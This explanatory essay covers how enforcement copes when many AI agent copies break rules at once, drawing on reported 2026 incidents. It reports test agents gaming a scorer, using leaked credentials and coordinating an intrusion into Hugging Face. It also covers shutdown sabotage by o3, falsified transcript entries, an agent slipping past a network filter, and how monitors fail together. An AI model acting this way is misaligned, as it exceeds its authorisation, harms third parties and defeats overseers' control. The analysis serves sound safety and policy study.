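In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed the attack from the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both organisations study risks from AI.

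OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

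Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. One agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

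Much of this traffic was about how to fool the program that scored the test. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day the same agent got into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. They wanted to find out how the scoring worked so they could fool a check that OpenAI was not actually running.

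About 700 agents took part in the attack. When it began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Common cause and contagion

The agents may have acted alike because they had the same weights and similar tasks (a common cause), or because they followed what they read on the board, as people drop litter where others have dropped it (contagion). There is good evidence that both happened.

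Impossible tasks were clearly part of the common cause. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

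Training probably also contributed, and every instance shared its effects. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place while agents were already using an earlier, unplanned message board, and in rare cases it rewarded them for improvising ways to communicate.

Agents also came up with the same ideas without contact. The agent that started the main board did not know that others in the same test had been leaving messages elsewhere for about five hours. Later, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes to cope with the volume of messages.

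A common cause doesn't explain the timing, though. OpenAI launched the agents in batches over several days. If each had turned to Hugging Face on its own, it would probably have done so at a similar stage of its run. Instead, agents that had been running for very different lengths of time joined within hours of one another on 11 July, after the first success. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%, and newcomers joined soon after finding it. The board also gave agents credentials and tools, so it increased their ability to take part as well as their inclination.

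Shared weights and impossible tasks explain why so many agents were trying to cheat, and the board explains why hundreds of them attacked the same company on the same day. Measuring each influence would take an experiment in which identical agents attempted the same tasks with and without a board. The investigators couldn't make that comparison from the records because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts it gave them by searching for agents that used the board.

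Most of the agents in the test never used it; at most 6% did, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. So having the same weights was not nearly enough to make an agent join.

Violations can also spread between agents that don't share weights. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the server. Laboratory research also suggests that models follow one another. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng, Chen and Wang showed language models other agents' answers to reasoning questions and found that the models tended to go along with the majority even when it was wrong. However, agreeing with a wrong answer is a much smaller step than joining an attack.

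### What the agents wrote about joining

These models write out their reasoning before acting, which gives some evidence of why agents joined. The investigators had an AI program classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scoring program or access to it | 97 |
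| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or doing a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of the listed categories concerns a lower chance of getting caught, so the attack looks like mass violation without enforcement swamping. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

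The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It was responding both to a problem the agents shared, the impossible task, and to the example of its peers.

A few agents held back. One described the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. When an agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

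Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Coordinating agents looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. One volunteer tried an experiment that apparently ended its run permanently, and others warned on the board against repeating it. Another agent backed out because it estimated the risk to its task at over 10% and thought the group would learn little.

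The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, since many volunteers had concluded they would fail anyway. Still, Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others to concentrate on their own tasks. The temptation to break a promise kept Al and Bob from defying the enforcer together, but it seems to have been much weaker among these agents.

### How much instances differ

In a British test the same month, instances of one model behaved differently in similar conditions. *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off some safety filters. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer programmer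 to accept malicious code, but he refused.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Instances of one model can overwhelm their overseers even when most of them comply. Nearly four-fifths of the Mythos 5 runs stayed within bounds, so its instances were far from perfectly correlated. But if 1,000 instances faced the same exercise and violated at the same rate, there would be about 210 violations, four times what the overseers in the earlier example could handle. Their capacity of 50 would be enough only if no more than 5% of the instances violated.

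The 21% figure is rough because it comes from only 43 runs, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. Those runs resemble the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, but other agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

The runs weren't completely separate. One agent publicly left accounts and instructions for other agents working on the exercise, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports, however, that four Mythos 5 runs independently used a technique that also appeared in the GPT-5.6 Sol run.

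The institute's researchers then repeated the exercise in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were not real people and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results, so models with different weights can share a fault in reasoning.

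Different AI models can also respond differently. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. An older model recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted signs that they were real but then decided they were simulated. Only the newest model, a research prototype, stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

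Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a far lower rate than nine in 43, but the models in those three incidents had internet access because of a faulty set-up, and a model in a properly sealed test had no such opportunity. An average over many safe situations is a poor guide to what a model's instances will do in an unusual one.

### The work of reviewing the records

Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million.

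The three investigators couldn't read so much material, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages, and some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific sign of it.

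The investigation was also limited because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and removed some details to protect trade secrets. The investigators couldn't run the internal model themselves. They estimated they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. These limits are unlikely to change the broad account of the board and the attack, but they make it harder to be sure how often agents refused to join or tried to hide their actions.

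Using another company's model as the reviewer would help only partly, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

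More reviewers might have helped OpenAI react faster, but its staff also misjudged warning signs they had already seen. On 27 June, an alert led them to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using the same kind of server as a message board, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. It connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

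### When AI output overwhelms human reviewers

AI can use up human reviewers' time even when no model is breaking a rule. The free program curl, which transfers data over the internet, runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who reported genuine security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that worthless reports written with AI had come to make up about a fifth of that year's submissions. Only about 5% of all submissions that year described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

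The project had a security team of seven. Three or four of them would look at each report, for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour each on every report, finding one real flaw takes about 60 hours of work when 5% of reports are genuine, and 20 hours when 15% are. A false report can take as long to check as a true one, because the team has to confirm that the flaw it describes doesn't exist.

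The small team was getting only about two reports a week at the time, but even that was a heavy load. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

The curl bug reports are an example of high volume, not of copies of one model tending to act alike. People decided to send the reports, nobody established that they had all used the same model, and many of the bad reports had nothing to do with AI. AI tools have also helped skilled researchers find real bugs in curl, but those reports need checking too. Better AI could therefore reduce the share of worthless reports and still leave the team with more work.

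## Which enforcement strategies work on many AI copies

Deterrence works on someone who can be identified, is still there when the punishment comes, and loses something when punished. A driver with a parking ticket meets all three conditions, but an AI instance may meet none. It can stop running an hour after it breaks a rule, it usually owns nothing, and the next instance may have no memory of what happened.

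Copying can also weaken a punishment. Suppose an instance gains 10 by breaking a rule and its overseers respond by shutting it down. If another copy can take over the task with a loss of only 1, the violation still yields a net gain of 9. More enforcement capacity won't help, because the violation is worthwhile even when punishment is certain.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests sanctions that might disadvantage an AI agent more. Overseers can lower its score, take away its tools or shared memory, or bar it from a marketplace. The paper describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. When the researchers penalised programs for pricing above the market average, collusion fell, and a large penalty nearly eliminated it.

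Those programs kept learning as they played, so the penalty worked as training. A language model's weights normally stay the same while it does a job, so punishing one instance teaches the next one nothing unless the developer uses the episode in later training or the next instance can read about it.

An AI agent can also escape a bad record. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who, while "Model A" is under sanction, releases "Model A.1" with its parameters shifted by 1%. A reputation system might treat the new model as a newcomer. A dishonest company can similarly close and reopen under another name, but altering a model takes less effort. If regulators make every altered version inherit the record, they will also penalise people who adapted the model for harmless purposes. There is no accepted standard for how much change makes a new model.

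Some remedies that work on people are much less effective on AI copies for the same reasons. Dynamic concentration frees enforcement capacity because people who stop violating mostly don't start again. If a developer starts 40 new instances every day and 26 of them violate, punishing today's 26 doesn't stop tomorrow's from violating. The authorities then need as much capacity to keep the group under control as they needed to bring it under control, so they have none left for the next group.

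Keeping violators from influencing one another is easier with AI than with people, because a developer can run each instance in a closed environment, while a city can't stop residents from noticing litter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened this isolation and removed shared services that agents might exploit. Isolation prevents agents from copying one another, but it doesn't remove a habit they all learned in training.

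### Holding AI agents liable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and hands some of the work to cheaper models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which of them chose to make the connection.

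The law could identify the person behind the AI, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identification. They think this is necessary but not enough, because that person may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what the AI would do. When a shop assistant commits a crime, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop. To punish an AI agent as well as the person behind it, the law would need what they call thick identification, which means working out which instances pursue a common goal and so count as one agent.

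A pair of twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates the difficulty of deterring AI copies. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only the guilty twin won't deter them, and the innocent one may even confess to protect her sister. In that case, the law has to punish both.

Instances of one model could resemble either pair. If one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, they might cooperate or compete, and nobody can tell which by inspecting their weights.

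To avoid the problem, Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", companies that people own and AI agents run. Each company would have a digital key, and the law would treat any act signed with that key as the company's own. The AI manager could give other instances limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A bank or shop would check the signature against a public register, and anyone harmed could sue the company.

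A company that lost its money could no longer buy computing time, so its AI manager couldn't pursue any goal. The manager would therefore have reason to obey the law and to share control only with instances that share its goals. Managers that chose badly would bankrupt their companies. Over time, the surviving companies should each behave like one agent with consistent goals, even if officials never learn how many AIs each one contains.

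This proposal would meet the conditions for deterrence, since the company persists, has a registered identity and can lose its assets. The signed records would also make violations easier to prove. But a company with $10,000 can't lose more than $10,000, however much harm it does. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, as in ordinary companies. They would rely on lawsuits against owners who put in too little money or commit fraud, and would accept wider liability if experience showed it was needed. These lawsuits would take up court time, which might be the scarcest enforcement capacity.

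Arbel and colleagues argue that the proposal needs only a system that pursues goals and changes its behaviour when the consequences change. They are answering the objection that punishment works through fear and pain, which AI may not feel. They built an online simulation in which language models respond to different legal penalties. This is modest evidence, because a model that reacts to penalties in a simulation may not take them into account during a difficult task.

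Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough money and power to stop obeying. One reply is that courts could see and confiscate a company's assets, and that a lawful way to acquire resources would make rebellion less attractive. Other AI-run companies would also want to protect the legal order they profit from. This last point is weaker if many of those companies use the same model, because whatever led one to rebel could lead the others to rebel at the same time.

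Critics also worry that AI-run companies would come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues say that someone will profit from automation in any case, and that governments could tax these companies and keep them out of critical industries. Both measures depend on voters and legislators keeping enough power to impose them.

### When copies share a goal

Suppose 100 instances each gain 10 by breaking a rule and lose 15 if punished, and the enforcer can punish only ten. If each instance cares only about its own result, announcing the order of punishment makes them all comply, as it did with Al and Bob.

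Now suppose the copies care only about their combined result. If all 100 comply, they give up 1,000. If all 100 violate, the authorities punish ten of them, and the group loses 150. So they violate, and changing the order of punishment makes no difference, because the group loses the same 150 whichever ten the authorities punish.

To deter the group, the authorities need a total penalty above 1,000, which takes a capacity of 67. They needed the same capacity to rule out universal violation when they chose whom to punish at random. A shared goal removes the advantage of an announced order because the group spreads the penalties over everyone, as random punishment does.

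If the 100 instances belong to several groups with separate goals, the authorities can put the groups in order, and the capacity they need then depends on the size of the largest group. A group of *n* instances gains 10*n* by violating, so 15*K* must exceed 10*n*.

| Instances that share a goal | Total gain from violating | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 |
| 20 | 200 | 14 |
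| 50 | 500 | 34 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 67 |

With five groups of 20, a capacity of 14 is enough if the punishment order lists all of one group before starting on the next. If the order mixes two groups evenly and both violate, the authorities punish only seven members of each, so each group loses 105 and gains 200. The authorities therefore have to know which instances belong to the same group, the same problem that Arbel and colleagues illustrate with the twins.

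A shared goal would also defeat leniency programmes, which break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. The truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents similar immunity for reporting one another. An agent that cares only about the group has no reason to accept immunity if confessing would hurt the others more than it helped the agent itself.

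Current evidence only weakly supports treating all copies of a model as such a group. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack took risks to get information for others, but shared information could also help each agent with its own test, and most agents never joined. Nobody threatened them with punishment, so the attack doesn't show whether any would have accepted a penalty to benefit the group.

Arbel and colleagues also cite a shutdown experiment by Palisade Research. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the warning also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, which could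 have affected the models even if they didn't value other copies.

Shared weights are therefore a poor guide to which instances share a goal. Instances working on one user's task, or exchanging messages about a common problem, are more likely to act as a group than unconnected instances of the same model. An enforcer who can't tell which instances share a goal should plan for the largest group that could plausibly form, and keep groups small by limiting contact between instances.

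### Pausing, retraining or withdrawing a model

A developer that hosts its own model can stop every instance at once without a trial, so one decision can end 1,000 simultaneous violations. Police have no comparable way to stop a crowd of rioters, and they have to prove a case against each person they prosecute.

Retraining also reaches every hosted copy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test of this, using tasks based on those behind the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of the tests. A newer model, Astra, never tried. At those rates, 1,000 instances of the older model would make about 560 attempts, and 1,000 instances of Astra would make none. However, OpenAI designed the test after studying the incident and knew what behaviour to train against, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

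After the attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet until it had made those runs more secure. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

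Four weeks after restarting the large run, OpenAI announced another pause. It said that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

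These pauses show that developers sometimes stop their models, at considerable cost. The second also shows that fixing the faults behind one incident may not prevent the next. But neither company withdrew a model the public was using. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI continued its work on customer products.

Withdrawing a public model would punish many people who had done nothing wrong. If one instance in 1,000 breaks a rule, stopping them all interrupts 999 lawful tasks for each violation, some perhaps in hospitals. A developer can limit the damage by switching off only one ability, such as internet access, or blocking only one kind of task. The developer will still make mistakes. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

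The developer also has a financial reason not to pause. Suppose a pause would cost it $40 million, and carrying on brings a one-in-ten chance of a $200 million penalty. The expected penalty is $20 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't pause. Kraakman describes this problem as a gatekeeper having too little reason of its own to prevent harm.

Competition makes pausing riskier for AI developers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026. A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals and lose its influence over how the industry develops. This is a reasonable argument for requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions rather than leaving the decision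 to each of them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents that included the Hugging Face attack. The state alleged that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and had misled people about safety. If the state wins a large enough penalty, other developers will have more reason to stop a dangerous model early.

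None of this works on a model whose weights the developer has released for anyone to download. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers. If 10,000 people run their own copies and some of those copies break the law, the authorities have to find and stop each one separately, so the people running them could again swamp enforcement. Stolen weights would create the same problem, as would a model that copied itself to computers outside its developer's control.

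### Using AI to enforce the rules

Developers can also use AI to expand enforcement capacity. If every working instance has an automatic monitor, the number of checks grows with the number of instances. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. At that ratio, monitoring 100,000 instances would take 100 times as much computing power as monitoring 1,000, but the share of activity monitored need not fall.

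In OpenAI's system, small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing in the system. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

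Suppose staff can check 20 alerts in half an hour and 500 arrive together. Under OpenAI's rule, the activities behind the 480 unchecked alerts should stop, whereas in a court with the same backlog, most of the 480 unprocessed defendants would probably escape punishment. Violators would therefore still face a high risk of interruption during a flood of violations. The rule would also interrupt lawful users whose work set off false alarms, and if there are many of them, the company will face pressure to relax it.

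The rule protects only against violations that the monitors notice. If each monitor misses one violation in ten, two monitors that make independent mistakes will together miss 10 out of 1,000 violations, while two copies that make the same mistakes will miss 100.

Shared mistakes matter most when they have the same cause as the violations. For example, a monitor that shared Mythos 5's tendency to dismiss real targets as simulated might accept that reasoning from an agent. It would then perform well on ordinary days but fail when hundreds of instances misbehaved at once.

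Monitors and the agents they watch could plausibly fail together, but nobody has measured how often this happens in practice. Researchers have found that different models make similar errors, which makes joint failure more likely. But finding a fault in someone else's work is often easier than avoiding it in one's own, and a monitor has no task of its own to finish by cheating.

Developers can reduce the risk by using monitors that work in different ways. For example, a detector trained on a model's internal activity does not have to rely on the model's explanation of what it is doing. People can also check a random sample of the cases that the monitors passed. If they read 300 and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that violations make up less than 1% of such cases. Like a random tax audit, this can reveal kinds of violation that the monitors have not learned to recognise.

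OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It may have little choice, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. But if the company replaces the random human checks too, it will lose its best way to find out whether the monitors are failing.

### Identifiers, registration and computing power

The simplest legal proposal is to give each AI agent a digital identifier that shows which system it is and who is responsible for it. Websites already prove their identity with similar certificates, and browsers check billions of them every day. An identifier would let a bank refuse an unknown agent and help investigators trace a known one, without anyone deciding what counts as a single AI. It would save the most work where many agents do business with a few large firms.

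An agent with an identifier can still be dishonest, and agents can use credentials that don't belong to them, as the Hugging Face attackers did. Blycha and colleagues note that existing technical systems can show that an agent had permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether its authority was valid.

One proposal is to register AI systems to identified people or organisations. Each system would carry its legal limits in a form that a computer could check before every action, and the responsible person or organisation could revoke its authority. The strongest argument for this is speed, since a court may take months to identify the owner of an agent that does its damage in an hour, while a check before each action can block an illegal one at once. A clear record of responsibility would also help companies insure themselves against harm.

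Registration works only if others refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues doubt that businesses would do this voluntarily, since some profit from anonymous customers and others would rather not pay for the checks. Voluntary refusal also wouldn't protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never chose to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues would require AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and would punish businesses that failed to check. Enforcement would then depend on the number of businesses willing to break the rule rather than the much larger number of AI instances.

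Governments could also require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers, keep records and cut off any customer whose agents cause serious harm. Every AI agent needs computing power, including one that runs on released weights or has no registered owner. A few large companies supply much of the computing power for rent, so the authorities would have fewer firms to supervise.

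This approach is most promising against large groups of agents, which need many powerful chips at once. It would do little about a small model on a home computer. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 post by Anthropic's security researchers, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*. If agents can copy themselves without a datacenter, violators will be able to avoid the providers, who will then be less able to stop them. A provider also sees mainly how much computing power a customer uses, and would have to inspect private work to learn what the agents were doing. Heavy penalties could lead it to cut off lawful customers on suspicion, as happened with internet providers and websites.

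### AI trained to follow the law

Identifiers, registration and duties on computing providers all help the authorities respond to violations. To prevent more violations, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings should have their own legal duties, and that developers should design them to refuse to break the law even when their users order it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an outside assessment, relates this proposal to the ordinary law of agency, under which human agents keep their own obligation to obey the law.

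The strongest argument for the proposal is that it doesn't depend on the risk of punishment. An instance that refuses to break the law regardless of its chance of getting caught will keep refusing when violators have overwhelmed the authorities. A taxpayer who pays out of duty behaves similarly, but a developer can give the same disposition to a million copies. Sharing that disposition would make mass violation less likely, whereas sharing a bad one makes it more likely.

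O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, so programmers don't have to translate each law into exact rules, as earlier writers often assumed. Their proposal is meant to supplement human liability, particularly in government, where legal immunity often protects both officials and the state. If an official needed thousands of people to carry out an illegal order, some would refuse, but thousands of obedient AI agents might all comply.

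Training may not make a model law-abiding. A model can learn to obey the law in familiar tests and still find an excuse to break it in a new situation. All its copies could also misread an unclear law in the same way, whereas some human officials would probably get it right.

Obeying the law would not prevent every kind of harm either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, a law against market manipulation may require proof that a trader intended to deceive, but many AI agents could distort prices together without any of them having an intention that a court would recognise. Law-following agents would need laws that account for what they do as a group.

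Perfect obedience could also make bad laws harder to resist, because mass defiance, such as the refusal to pay the poll tax, would be less likely to overwhelm a government with unlimited AI officials. O'Keefe and colleagues partly address this by prioritizing core constitutional and criminal law, so that an agent would refuse orders that violated citizens' constitutional rights. This protects people only if the constitution grants them the relevant right and the agents' developers and the courts interpret it the same way.
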